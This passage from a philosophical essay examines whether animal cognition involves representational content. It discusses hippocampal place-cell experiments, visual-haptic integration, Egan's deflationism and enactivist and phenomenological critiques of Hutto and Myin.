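The rat is the standard example because there are decades of recordings from its hippocampus. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported cells there, now called place cells, that fire mainly when a rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. In 1976 O'Keefe reported that 20 of the first 26 such cells he described fired according to where the animal was. As Segundo-Ortin and Hutto explain, the tendency of different place cells to fire together mirrors the distances between the places they respond to. This is the structural resemblance that interests philosophers. The cells' physical arrangement in the brain doesn't match the arrangement of the places.

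Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, report place-cell activity that a sceptic would find harder to treat as a mere response to the rat's arrival at a place. They recorded as many as 250 hippocampal cells at once while each of four rats moved around an arena two metres square, with 36 wells that could hold liquid chocolate. On every other trip the chocolate was in the same "home" well, which the experimenters changed each day. On the trips in between, the rat had to search for it in a well it couldn't predict. The experimenters never repeated an unpredictable well during the first 19 trials of the day, so each trip home in that period joined a start and a goal in a new combination. The rats took shorter and quicker routes to the home well than to the others, which showed that they remembered it.

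When a rat stood still, its place cells sometimes fired one after another in an order that corresponded to a path across the arena. Pfeiffer and Foster knew where each cell fired when the rat was walking about, so they could infer a series of places from the firing. They identified 2,028 of these sequences, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average and traced paths 40 centimetres to two metres long. When the rat was away from home, the sequences ended at home more often than at any other well. They matched the path the rat was about to take much better than the one it had just taken, including during the first 19 trials. They also fitted its future path better than they fitted the direction of its head, so the match wasn't just due to the rat looking where it was about to go.

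The case for accuracy conditions is that the firing corresponds to a route to somewhere the rat isn't, and the chocolate either is or isn't at the end of that route. If the sequence had ended at yesterday's home well, it would be natural to say that the rat's brain had misrepresented the chocolate's location. The philosophers Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski conclude that rats use their place cells to plan routes, much as a traveller uses a map, and Nicholas Shea interprets the evidence similarly.

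But the sequences may be more like the husband's shopping list than a map. When a rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences still tended to match its path, and home appeared in them less. If a sequence leads to one well and the rat then goes to another, the rat may have changed its mind without anything having been inaccurate. As plans, the sequences would have satisfaction conditions in the narrow sense. The lasting pattern of place cells, together with whatever marks one well as home, is a better candidate for accuracy conditions.

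Later experiments have studied place cell firing when rats make mistakes. Zheng, Hwaun and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, trained four rats to stop at a marked place on a circular track, and then to find it again without the marker after a 30-second delay. As the rats ran, each sequence tended to cover a longer stretch of track on correct trials than on trials where they stopped in the wrong place. During rests, the sequences came to favour paths that ended at the reward, but only on correct trials. This connects the firing with success. It would be better evidence of misrepresentation if, on error trials, the sequences had favoured the wrong place where the rat then stopped, rather than just lacking a bias towards the right one.

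Sequences have also been linked to future behaviour in other tasks. *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, a review, describes a maze in which trained rats' sequences just before a choice were more likely to follow the correct path than the incorrect one. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* describes recordings from 2026 in which sequences in the three seconds before animals set off distinguished the destinations they were about to head for. But animals can apparently reach a stable goal by new routes without a working hippocampus, judging by the title *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus*. Pfeiffer and Foster, by contrast, moved their goal every day because they expected a changing goal to engage the hippocampus more. So the map, if it is one, may matter most when a rat has recently learned where to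 go.

### Resemblance without content

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto agree that the rat's brain structurally resembles its surroundings, and that the resemblance helps to explain how the rat gets to its food. They deny only that the resemblance amounts to content. We can work out from the tides roughly where the Moon is, and what we then say about the Moon will be true or false. But the sea doesn't represent the Moon, however closely its rise and fall corresponds to the Moon's position. On their view, O'Brien and Opie have confused a resemblance that lets somebody judge accurately with a resemblance that is itself accurate.

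The tide is a fairly easy case, since the sea doesn't use its level to deal with the Moon. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require a mechanism that succeeds because one of its parts resembles the target well enough, and that can fail because the resemblance is too poor. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply that this adds a cause but no content. If the pattern in a rat's brain matches the arena badly, the rat will go astray, but the mismatch can cause this without the rat representing the arena falsely. Myin gave much the same answer about the songbird, whose brain corresponds to a song that no part of the brain specifies.

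The philosopher Jonny Lee offers a further reply. He thinks that if a system detects a mismatch between an inner model and some feature of its task, and adjusts its behaviour, we need the notions of error and accuracy to understand how it works, and that this justifies crediting it with content. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto answer with the example of a machine that tries keys in a lock. When a key meets resistance, the machine goes on to the next, until one turns. It responds to mismatches between keys and lock, but no part of it represents the lock as having any particular shape.

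This is a good answer to Lee because it shows that self-correction alone is not enough, but I think it is a weaker answer to the evidence from rats. The machine detects a wrong key by pushing it into the lock. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats were standing still, often far from the chocolate, when their cells fired in the order of a path they had yet to take. They had no contact with the home well that could reveal a mismatch, so if the sequences help a rat set off in the right direction, they do so before any such contact.

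Segundo-Ortin and Hutto also argue that a map counts as a representation partly because somebody consults it, and they think nobody has shown that the rat's brain consults its place cells. Johnson and Redish (2007) watched rats pause at a fork where a wrong turn meant about three metres of extra running. While a rat paused, the cells for places along one branch fired, and then the cells for places along the other. It looks as if the rat is comparing two routes, which would require a further process to evaluate them, as Johnson and Redish themselves pointed out, and it was unclear where or how this happened. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto prefer Shaun Gallagher's suggestion that the early firing is already part of the action, much as drawing back an arm is part of throwing a ball.

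Gallagher's suggestion fits the sequences that match what the rat does next. It fits the fork badly, because the rat can take only one branch, and the firing for the other branch isn't the beginning of anything it does. Pfeiffer and Foster also mention evidence that the bursts of activity accompanying these sequences play a role in working memory, from experiments that timed electrical stimulation to the bursts. So other parts of the brain probably use the bursts in some way, though these experiments don't show whether they use them to compare routes.

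Suppose someone finds the missing process, and the rat's brain does compare routes before choosing one. This wouldn't affect Segundo-Ortin and Hutto's argument about the tides, and they could still say that all this happens without content. I find it hard to think of an experiment that would then change their minds. A defender of modest content could point to a pattern in the brain, a place the rat uses it to deal with, and a resemblance between the two whose closeness affects whether the rat succeeds. If this is all that accuracy requires, the pattern has accuracy conditions. For content, Segundo-Ortin and Hutto also require that the pattern specify the place as being some way. They can define content like this, but a critic who uses the word more broadly isn't making a factual mistake about rats.

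### Weighing sight against touch

People often look at an object while they handle it, and sight and touch sometimes give conflicting information. Ernst and Banks (2002) studied such conflicts in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* ("haptic" means by active touch). Four people judged which of two raised ridges was taller, by sight, by touch, or with both. A typical ridge was 55 millimetres high. They saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots in a mirror, and felt it with a finger and thumb through devices that pushed back like a solid object. Ernst and Banks could therefore make the ridge look one height and feel another. They also made sight less reliable by scattering the dots in depth, at four levels from no scatter to a great deal.

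They first measured how well people did with one sense. By touch, two ridges had to differ by about 8.5 per cent of their height before people could tell them apart reliably, which meant choosing the taller one 84 per cent of the time. By sight, the figure was about 4 per cent with clear dots and 20 per cent with the most scattered ones. The size of this threshold reflects how much a sense's estimates vary from one occasion to the next. Statistical theory gives the best way to combine two such estimates. If $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_H^2$ are the variances of the visual and haptic estimates, sight should have the weight

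$$w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_H^2}$$

and touch should have the rest. For example, if touch has four times the variance of sight, sight gets a weight of 0.8. A ridge that looks 58 millimetres high and feels 52 should then seem 56.8 millimetres high.

With the thresholds that Ernst and Banks measured, the formula gives sight a weight of roughly 0.8 when the dots are clear and 0.15 when they are most scattered. People behaved much as the formula predicts. They relied mainly on sight when the dots were clear and mainly on touch when they were most scattered, and they could detect smaller differences with both senses than with either alone. The amount of scatter changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so they must have adjusted the weights during the one second in which they saw and felt each ridge. None of them noticed that what they saw sometimes differed from what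 they felt.

Matthen argues in *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism* that a system couldn't reconcile conflicting estimates from different senses without content. If a ridge looks 58 millimetres high but feels 52 millimetres high, at least one estimate is wrong, and the brain has to settle on one height. To do so, it has to take account of how reliable each sense is, so Matthen thinks it needs content about the reliability of other content. More generally, he holds that a state has content because the system around it treats it in a way that suits the information it carries. Merely covarying with the height of a ridge isn't enough to meet this condition, but a state might meet it if the system gives it less influence as it becomes less reliable.

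The last page of Ernst and Banks's paper weakens the point about reliability. They describe one population of neurons that responds to seen heights and another that responds to felt heights. The visual activity peaks sharply at one height when the view is clear and spreads out when the view is poor. Multiplying the two patterns gives a result nearer to the sharper peak. A brain that worked like this would give each sense the right weight without calculating its variance, so nothing in it would need to represent how reliable the senses are, which should suit an enactivist.

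The estimates of height are still there, however, and one can ask whether they are accurate. The experiment doesn't directly show that they are, or that they could be. Variance measures how much estimates scatter, and the readings of a bathroom scale that is always two kilos too heavy scatter very little. Ernst and Banks assumed that sight and touch are right on average. Hutto and Myin could therefore say that the brain favours whichever of its responses is steadier, without mentioning accuracy. Matthen would want to know why steadiness should matter. The usual answer is that favouring the steadier sense brings the combined estimate closer to the true height, if the senses are right on average. That answer treats the brain's response as an estimate of something.

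Another difficulty is that Ernst and Banks tested adults who were answering a question about which ridge was taller. Hutto and Myin already accept that such an answer has content. They only have to deny that the earlier weighting, which the observers were unaware of, has content.

### Content as the scientist's gloss

Perhaps scientists need words like "estimate" and "error" even though they describe nothing in the brain. The philosopher Frances Egan defends a view of this kind in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). In *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she argues that the brain has real states that can be called representations, but that no special relation ties them to things in the world. On her view, their content is a gloss, an informal description that theorists add for their own purposes.

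In David Marr's theory of how we see edges, for example, the brain first takes in the brightness of points across the image and computes how quickly the brightness changes from point to point. Egan's explanation of how someone sees the edge of a table would include this mathematical function, the steps that compute it, and the neurons that carry out the steps. It would also include the fact that in our normal surroundings sharp changes in brightness usually occur at the edges of things. She thinks this is enough. A theorist who also says that a neural state represents an edge can sort the state's occurrences into accurate ones and mistakes, which is useful, but the state has accuracy conditions only relative to that gloss.

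Likewise, whether a theorist says that the frog's brain state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing" depends on whether she is studying the frog's role in the pond's ecosystem, its survival or how it catches prey. Egan holds that there is no further fact about which of these meanings is right.

Egan's view lets Hutto and Myin's critics use the word "content" for animals, but it doesn't give them much of what they wanted from it. She agrees with Hutto and Myin that a frog's brain state isn't accurate or inaccurate in itself, though unlike them she keeps inner states that compute. She also disagrees with them about people. Hutto and Myin think that language users have contents of their own, while Egan treats the content of people's beliefs as a gloss too. As Orlandi (2026) explains in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan compares saying that someone believes it is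 raining to saying that a room is at 20°C. The number helps us pick out a physical state of the room, and the sentence "it is raining" helps us pick out a state of the person.

Orlandi isn't persuaded by the argument from the frog, which the review presents with a toad instead. We may be unable to decide whether the toad's neurons represent "food" or "moving wormlike thing", but it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. Some answers are plainly wrong, and how the toad's visual system works in its surroundings helps to determine which. Egan also argues that a state of the same kind could have had another content in another system. Orlandi replies that an aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on where someone puts it, but may still really measure altitude in an aeroplane. The example is a little awkward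 for a realist, since people decide what to use barometers for, but Orlandi is right that a state can really have one content in one system even if it could have had a different content in another.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question whether Egan can be a realist about vehicles if she isn't one about their contents. Neuroscientists identify a vehicle by looking for brain activity that goes with a stimulus or a movement, supposing that the activity represents that thing, and then revising their idea of the vehicle. They may start with the firing rate of one cell and end with the timing of activity across a whole population. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is part of the science rather than a comment on it. They also allow that a finished theory might describe the same tissue in purely causal terms. Content would then be indispensable for finding the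 mechanism but absent from the account of how it works, which Egan could accept.

Heemskerk (2025) offers a more direct challenge in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, looking for a case in which scientists tell two brain states apart by their content alone. The example is Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition in macaques. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape, such as the position of the hairline, and 25 for its appearance, such as skin tone. Each face cell has its own preferred pattern of 50 values. It multiplies each number for the face by the corresponding value and adds up the results. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, but they all compute the same kind of function. Heemskerk argues that mathematics therefore can't distinguish the two types of cell, and that we need to mention what they represent.

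Egan can reply that she already lets the theory include facts about what normally goes with what, such as the fact that one cell's firing follows the hairline and another's follows the skin. Heemskerk would need content to be more than that, and he proposes that a state represents only what the rest of the brain can recover from it. Researchers with a computer may extract much from a group of neurons that the animal can't. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct faces from about 200 cells, and they suggested that the macaque's brain reads them in a similar way, which Heemskerk admits still needs testing. The same standard would be demanding for the rats. Pfeiffer and Foster could read a path home from the firing of place cells, but we would need to know whether the rat's brain can read it too.

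## The view that there is content without representation

The argument over place cells is about whether something in a rat's brain carries content. Phenomenologists, who work in a tradition begun by Edmund Husserl that describes experience as it is for whoever has it, doubt that the brain is the right place to look. They and many enactivists agree with Hutto and Myin that a cat can stalk a sparrow without anything inside it standing for the sparrow. But they think the stalking still has content, namely the way the sparrow appears to the cat, perhaps as almost close enough to pounce on.

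### Two assumptions about content

Evan Thompson defended this view in a 2018 review of *Evolving Enactivism*. He thinks Hutto and Myin conflate the question of whether there can be content without correctness conditions with the question of whether there can be correctness conditions without representations.

Hutto and Myin's conclusion depends on two claims. They say that content requires correctness conditions, and they apparently also assume that only representations can have correctness conditions. If both claims are true, a cat that represents nothing has no correctness conditions and therefore no content. But perhaps the way the sparrow appears to the cat is content even if it can't be correct or incorrect. Or perhaps the cat's stalking can be correct or incorrect although nothing in the cat represents the sparrow. Either possibility would block the conclusion.

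Thompson doesn't choose firmly between them. He says the way an object appears to an animal lacks correctness conditions "in the representationalist sense", but that other norms may apply to it. Hutto and Myin's wording is surprisingly close, since they say only that ur-intentionality lacks correctness conditions of a representational kind. Both sides therefore accept that the cat's stalking can go well or badly but deny that the cat represents anything.

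Hutto and Myin think that biological function supplies all the norms of basic cognition. Thompson thinks that basic cognition is also subject to intentional norms, which biological norms can't explain. Suppose the cat moves its head to see the sparrow round a flowerpot and gets a better view. On Thompson's approach, "better" can describe how the sparrow appears to this cat, and not only how such movements helped its ancestors to eat.

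### How things appear to an animal

Thompson's notion of content includes both the object and the way it appears to the agent, which depends on the agent's skills, feelings and motives. This way of appearing is a mode of presentation, and Thompson treats it as relational. In Frege's example, by contrast, the mode of presentation seems to be in the mind of the person, say Ava, who thinks of Venus as Hesperus. A garden wall looks to a healthy cat like something to jump on to, and to an old cat with bad hips like a barrier. The difference lies in what the same wall offers each cat, given what its body can do, and needn't involve different pictures in their heads.

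Maurice Merleau-Ponty had argued for something similar in *The Structure of Behavior*. According to *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism* (Kee, 2018), he rejected the behaviourist picture in which a stimulus triggers a separate response. On his view, an animal's movement is what it is only as part of what the animal is doing over time. A crouch, for example, is part of a stalk because of what comes before and after it. Likewise, the animal's surroundings have their significance only because of its interests, history and abilities.

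Hutto and Myin reply that Frege's distinction between an object and its mode of presentation doesn't apply to basic minds, and that anyone who gives it up but keeps directedness has accepted their view. Thompson answers that Frege was writing about language and linguistic thought. Even if we drop his distinction for cats, walls may still appear to cats in one way or another, and Hutto and Myin offer no argument against this.

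Mark Rowlands doubts that anything could be directed at an object without a mode of presentation. *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* reports his point that whatever relates a frog's state to flies relates it equally to the undetached parts of flies and to brief stages of their lives. Rowlands concludes that we can't specify what the frog is directed at unless we know how it appears to the frog. Hutto and Myin can reply that these are not competing answers, since a frog that swallows a fly also swallows its parts. Similarly, a wrestler grapples with his opponent's undetached arms, and we can still say whom he is wrestling. But Matthen used the wrestling example to ask what is mental about such a relation, and this reply leaves his question unanswered.

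Hutto and Myin allow that animals can experience things "under aspects", so the wall can look a certain way to the cat without the cat representing it as being that way. Thompson agrees, but they disagree about the role this look plays in explaining the cat's directedness. Hutto and Myin treat the look as a matter of what experience is like, and explain the directedness by its history. For Thompson, the look is part of the directedness. The cat is directed at the wall as something to jump on to, and a full description of what the cat is doing has to mention this.

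Relational modes of presentation are some help with Fido, the dog who chases Tibby after mistaking her for her twin Tabby. The two cats look alike to him and offer him the same sort of chase, which explains why he runs after either. But Tibby really does offer him a chase, so it is hard to find his mistake in that relation. The empty tree is a harder problem, because there is no cat in it to appear to him in any way. Thompson could say that the tree appears to Fido as having a cat in it, but that appearance seems plainly wrong, which suggests that it has accuracy conditions. Thompson could accept this and insist that accuracy doesn't require an inner representation, but he would then need to explain what makes the appearance inaccurate.

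### Whether the dispute is about a word

Hutto and Myin prefer to speak of contentless intentionality. They call the phenomenologists' use of "content" "lax and liberal" and "utterly anodyne", and say it will probably "breed only confusion", because most analytic philosophers assume that content entails correctness conditions.

The charge that this view is anodyne rests on a misreading. Hutto and Myin take nonrepresentational content to be "simply whatever object a given intentional attitude targets". If phenomenologists meant only that, a frog's content would be the fly, and Hutto and Myin could accept that frogs have content without anything following from it. But Thompson also counts how the fly appears to the frog as part of the content.

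The worry about confusion is more reasonable. Someone who learned the word "content" from Crane and hears that a cat's perception has content will expect to be told under what conditions that perception is correct. Thompson thinks it narrow-minded to appeal to what most analytic philosophers assume, given how much phenomenology has influenced research on embodied cognition. He has a point, but phenomenologists can't expect everyone else to adopt their usage either. An adjective in front of "content" would prevent most of the confusion.

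Agreeing about the word "content" wouldn't end the disagreement. Tom Froese, an enactivist of Thompson's school, sides with Hutto and Myin about the word. In a 2014 review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, he says that consistent opponents of representation should give up all talk of the content of perceptual experience. But he also complains that Hutto and Myin don't account for an organism's own perspective on the world. They treat the brain and the environment as equal partners in cognition, whereas Froese says that we always perceive our surroundings from the point of view of our bodies, and never the other way round. This is very nearly Thompson's objection, made without the word "content". Even if Hutto and Myin won the argument about terminology, they would still have to explain how a wall comes to look a certain way to a cat.

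Thompson's review came out while Hutto and Myin were publishing a series of blog posts on their book. In their reply, they said the review usefully identified matters that needed clarification, and they defended their method of adapting other people's theories, but they didn't address his two questions. They came closest to doing so in a later post, with their remark about aspects.

Kee also thinks that the dispute is more than terminological, but holds Thompson's side partly responsible for its obscurity. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, Thompson and others apply words such as "subjectivity" and "freedom", in a minimal sense, to bacteria. Kee would reserve phenomenological descriptions for sentient creatures, as Merleau-Ponty seems to have done. This restriction makes Thompson's idea of content easier to defend. If content includes how things appear to an agent, a bacterium to which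 nothing appears has no content. Thompson might say that sugar is significant for a bacterium because it needs sugar to stay alive, but being significant for something isn't the same as appearing to it.

### Skilled action

Thompson's best candidate for correctness without representation is skilled action, as Hubert Dreyfus described it. Dreyfus argued that someone absorbed in a skilled activity responds directly to what the situation calls for. The person is directed at things without relying on propositions in the mind or brain states with meanings. To support this view, Dreyfus combined Merleau-Ponty's descriptions of perception with the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's models of the brain as a dynamical system. According to Thompson, none of the three would call this directedness contentless or exempt it from norms.

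Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, give the example of a girl learning to ride a bicycle. Before she can ride, she knows that bicycles are for riding, because she has seen other people do it. Once she has learned, the pedals and handlebars offer her something they didn't offer before. She doesn't think about each movement, and would probably fall off if she tried to. When her balance is slightly wrong, she senses it at once and corrects it.

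For Searle, an agent experiences her movements as caused by her intention. Dreyfus, and Kiverstein and Rietveld after him, say that she experiences them as caused by the situation, as when a bend in the road seems to make the rider lean. On their account, she has no goal in mind for her body to match, so no state of hers has the world-to-mind direction of fit that Searle gives to intentions. This is more convincing for the lean than for the whole ride. She may well intend to get to school, and if she ends up at the swimming pool, her intention has failed as Searle describes, because what she did does not match it.

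The girl's lean is still subject to a norm, since she can lean too far or not far enough. Dreyfus would say that this norm needs no representation, because the bend, her speed and her weight together determine how far she should lean. She can be drawn towards the right angle without having an idea of it. But a marble is also drawn to the bottom of a bowl, and we don't think it is getting anything wrong on the way down. The girl differs from the marble in that she can feel herself going wrong. A follower of Searle will say that this feeling represents her as leaning too far, even though she can't put it into words, since Searle never required words.

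So Dreyfus needs a feeling that lets the rider know she is off balance but doesn't represent her as off balance. Perhaps there are such feelings. An itch makes us scratch, and it isn't obvious that it represents our skin as being any particular way. But a sense of leaning too far to the left seems more informative than an itch, and Dreyfus's description of how riding feels doesn't show that this sense isn't a representation. The rider also makes many small corrections without noticing them. If she feels nothing when she makes them, it is unclear why a norm of skilled action applies to them and not just a norm of biological function.

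### Skilled intentionality

Kiverstein and Rietveld turn Dreyfus's description into a general account of directedness, which they call skilled intentionality. It relies on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the possibilities of action that the environment offers an animal. For example, a chair affords sitting to a person but not to a fish. Kiverstein and Rietveld tie affordances to a form of life, by which they mean the fairly stable ways a kind of animal does things. All the affordances available in a form of life make up its landscape, and the few that matter to one animal at a particular moment, given its needs, make up that animal's field.

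Kiverstein and Rietveld give the example of a rabbit nibbling a carrot near its hole. When something rustles in the bushes, the carrot still matters to the rabbit, but less than before, and the hole becomes the most attractive thing around. The rabbit was ready to run for the hole the whole time it was eating. They explain such shifts by a tendency towards an "optimal grip". An animal is always somewhat out of balance with its surroundings, because it is hungry or tired or in danger, and the affordances that stand out to it are the ones that would improve its situation. It feels this imbalance as a tension, and part of its skill is knowing how to reduce it.

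Kiverstein and Rietveld agree with Hutto and Myin that this directedness needs no representations. They call it "intentionality without mental content", and so give up the word "content", which Thompson wants to keep. They object to Hutto and Myin's idea that evolution and learning leave an organism "set up to be set off" by certain things. They take this to mean that each response has its own trigger, and say that missile guidance systems and thermostats have response tendencies like that. They concede that a tick may be little more than a set of such tendencies. It hangs on a branch until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, drops, runs about in the fur until it finds warmth, and then burrows. But they think a rabbit has skills and understands what its surroundings offer.

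Hutto and Myin could easily accommodate the rabbit. It might have several response tendencies at once, and the rustle might strengthen one and weaken another. Their account does not limit an animal to one target at a time. Kiverstein and Rietveld accept that the two accounts are compatible, so their complaint is mainly that ur-intentionality is incomplete, because it leaves out what makes one target matter more than another.

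Kiverstein and Rietveld differ more deeply from Hutto and Myin over norms. A weaver bird can knot grass into a nest well or badly, and it adjusts when its hold on the material is poor. Kiverstein and Rietveld say that this standard is the bird's own and comes from its practical understanding of what it can do with grass. Hutto and Myin explain directedness without appealing to such understanding, mainly by what helped the bird's ancestors and what the bird has learned. The two pairs also disagree about people. Hutto and Myin separate directedness without content from directedness with content, while Kiverstein and Rietveld think there is one kind of directedness that takes different forms in different lives, and that talking is one more skill.

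It is unclear how much "grip" and "understanding" explain. In a comment under Hutto and Myin's post on ur-intentionality, Carl Sachs, whose work on animal minds they draw on, welcomes the notion but isn't convinced that it lets us do without representations. He suggests that an animal might use short-lived representations, quite unlike claims, to maintain a good enough grip on its affordances. If that is possible, showing that a weaver bird has a good or bad grip on its grass doesn't show that it manages without representing the grass. We can also misperceive affordances, as when a rotten bench looks fit to sit on. Schlicht and Starzak (2019) conclude in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition* that perceiving affordances involves accuracy conditions.

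### From the brain to the experience

Alva Noë objects to how Hutto and Myin reach their conclusion. His *The enactive approach* (2021) starts from what he calls presence, the fact that the world shows up for us. When we look at a tomato, we see only the front, yet the back seems to be there too. On Noë's theory, the back is present because we have practical knowledge of how moving would bring it into view, not because we fill it in with an inner picture. Animals without language can have such knowledge too.

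Hutto and Myin begin their 2013 book with things that people and animals do, such as keeping track of someone's gaze or watching the sun rise. They say that no inner manipulation of contents underlies these activities, and that basic minds don't represent how the world might be. Noë calls this a non sequitur. Suppose Ava is watching the sunrise and nothing in her brain represents it. Her watching could still be about the sunrise. A car can drive to Lisbon even though no single part of it can, and Ava may likewise be in touch with the sunrise in a way that no part of her is.

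To close the gap, one could add the premise that if an experience is about something, then something inside the person or animal must represent that thing. Noë calls this "the chief dogma of internalism". It would be an awkward premise for Hutto and Myin, who insist that cognition isn't all in the head. Anyone who thinks that Ava's relation to the sunrise involves her eyes, her movements and the sun itself has no obvious reason to insist that her brain must also represent the sunrise.

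Noë is right about how some of Hutto and Myin's passages read. They move from the absence of representing structures to the absence of content as if the first settled the second. But Hutto and Myin have another premise available, which is that nothing has content unless it depends on shared practices of making claims. This premise would apply to whole animals as much as to states of their brains, and it is not about what is in the head. It also fits what they say about people, because they don't think Ava's judgement that the milk is off gets its content from a brain state that has content by nature. With this premise, however, the argument no longer relies on the absence of inner representations. It depends entirely on why content should need shared practices, which is what Thompson and Noë want to know.

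Noë adds that Hutto and Myin in effect deny that anything shows up for an animal without language. On their account, perceptual experience may prompt beliefs but has no content of its own. Noë compares this to the old theory of sense data, on which we are directly aware only of sensations and must infer the world from them. He also objects to the phrase "set up to be set off", which he thinks describes a robot waiting for a trigger rather than an animal doing something.

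This charge goes too far. Noë doesn't think experience has to make claims for the world to be present in it, so he can't infer from Hutto and Myin's denial of such claims that nothing is present. He is aware of this, and his real complaint is that they offer no other account of presence. Hutto and Myin rejected the charge in a reply, *Re-affirming experience, presence, and the world*, and their earlier remark that animals experience things under aspects supports them. But that remark doesn't supply the missing account, because it doesn't explain why a wall that makes an animal jump should also look like anything to it.

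Hutto, in turn, has suspected Noë of backsliding. In *Knowing what?*, Hutto (2005) argued that the theory Noë developed with the psychologist Kevin O'Regan is presented as based on skill but slips easily into more conservative ways of thinking, on which perceivers know facts. Noë answers that knowing how one's movements affect what one sees is a practical ability, and that knowing facts depends on practical understanding in any case.

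Noë rejects inner representations as firmly as Hutto and Myin do, and he rejects them even in language, where Hutto and Myin accept them. Like Froese, he would rather avoid the word "content". He disagrees with Hutto and Myin about what animals can do. He says that an animal without language can find out where the nuts are or spot the predator that is stalking it, and that these are ways of being in touch with how things are. He also once disagreed with Thompson, because he thought that we make our experience and not the world, whereas Thompson and Varela said that organisms bring forth a world. Noë now thinks the difference is small, since what we do changes the situations we are in. Thompson (2025) discusses the comparison in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*.

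### Directed organisms with representing parts

One can also use Noë's distinction between an animal and its parts against the phenomenologists. If we can't infer what an animal's experience is like from the absence of representations in its brain, then we can't infer what is in the brain from a description of experience either. The girl on the bicycle isn't thinking about any of her movements, but her brain could still contain many models of them.

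Schlicht and Starzak argue against the claim that we perceive affordances directly. Gallagher, for example, says that he sees his red car directly, and that how the brain combines its colour and shape is a problem for neuroscientists and not for perceivers. If that is a claim about how seeing feels, it doesn't conflict with a theory on which the brain represents colour and shape. If it is a claim about the brain, the evidence is against it. Brain damage can impair someone's perception of colour or movement and leave the rest of their vision intact, which suggests that the brain processes these features separately before the person sees a car as something to drive. Hutto and Myin can accept the processing and deny that it represents anything. But they then have to say what the processing does, and Schlicht and Starzak find enactivists vague about this.

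Schlicht proposes that whole organisms are directed, while their mental states and inner mechanisms represent. This would make both sides partly right. He illustrates the proposal with the magnetic bacteria. If someone moves one from the southern hemisphere to the northern, its magnet leads it towards oxygen that kills it. Dretske took this to be misrepresentation. Schlicht thinks the question of what the magnet represents arises only if we assume that whatever is directed must represent. In his view, the bacterium is directed at safe water, and its magnet is just a part that gets it there.

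Schlicht takes his account of this directedness from Thompson, not from Hutto and Myin. A living cell makes its own components, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and to do this it has to take in some substances and get rid of others. Sugar is a chemical that becomes food only in relation to a cell that needs it. These needs give the cell something to be directed at. A candle flame also maintains itself, but it doesn't produce its own boundary or regulate what crosses it, so Thompson and Schlicht can answer the suspicion that flames are directed at things too.

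Schlicht agrees with Hutto and Myin that such simple creatures are directed without representing anything, but disagrees with them about creatures with brains. He thinks that the right kind of nervous system can produce representations without language, and that these allow an animal to be directed at things that are absent or don't exist. For example, a child who pretends that a banana is a telephone has to keep in mind something that isn't there. He also suggests that cognition may require a central system that combines information from several sources, perhaps using representations. A bacterium would then be directed but not cognitive, whereas Hutto and Myin think bacteria already have basic cognition.

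The two halves of the proposal are harder to separate in animals that have both. Suppose that a rat's place cells represent the way to the chocolate, and that this is why the rat heads for the well. The rat is directed at the well as a place with chocolate in it, and this seems to be because of what its brain represents, so the content of the mechanism affects how the well appears to the rat. Schlicht can still say that the rat, not its hippocampus, is looking for chocolate. But he can't explain the rat's directedness without first explaining how a pattern of firing comes to represent a well. He leaves that task for another occasion, and most philosophers who have attempted it have turned to information and biological function.

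## Whether information and biological function can yield content

A theory of content has to explain why a thought that blossoms are forming is about blossoms, and not about pigs flying or nothing at all, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. If a rat's place cells represent the way to the chocolate, that needs the same kind of explanation. Naturalists about content want to explain it using only what the sciences already recognise, without taking meaning for granted. They usually appeal to information and biological function. Hutto and Myin agree that nobody has found anything better, but they think information and function explain only how an animal is directed at things.

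### A dilemma about information

Hutto and Myin call the naturalist's difficulty the hard problem of content, and they raise it by asking what "information" means. Cognitive scientists say that the senses pick up information and the brain stores it. Suppose they mean covariance, so that one thing carries information about another if the two vary together lawfully, or reliably enough. Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, quotes this definition from Hutto and Myin's first book. There is nothing mysterious about smoke carrying information about fire in this sense. But smoke has no content that could be true or false, so it can't be wrong, even though it can mislead people, as the car in the neighbour's driveway can.

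Suppose instead that information is more than covariance, so that a signal from the frog's eye contains a message, such as that there is a fly ahead. A message can be true or false, and a naturalist who starts with messages in nerves has assumed what she set out to explain. Covariance is natural but has no content, so neither notion of information explains how content arises in nature.

This dilemma leaves out the possibility that covariance might become content when something is added to it, as Matthen points out in *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*. He agrees that content has properties such as truth and reference, and that covariance alone can't supply them. But he rejects Hutto and Myin's inference that a state with content must carry some "meatier" kind of information, because the extra properties might come from what a system does with ordinary covariance.

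Hutto and Myin know about this possibility, which teleosemantics develops. Their case therefore rests less on the dilemma than on their reasons for thinking that adding biological function to information does not yield content.

### Dretske and the dog in the kitchen

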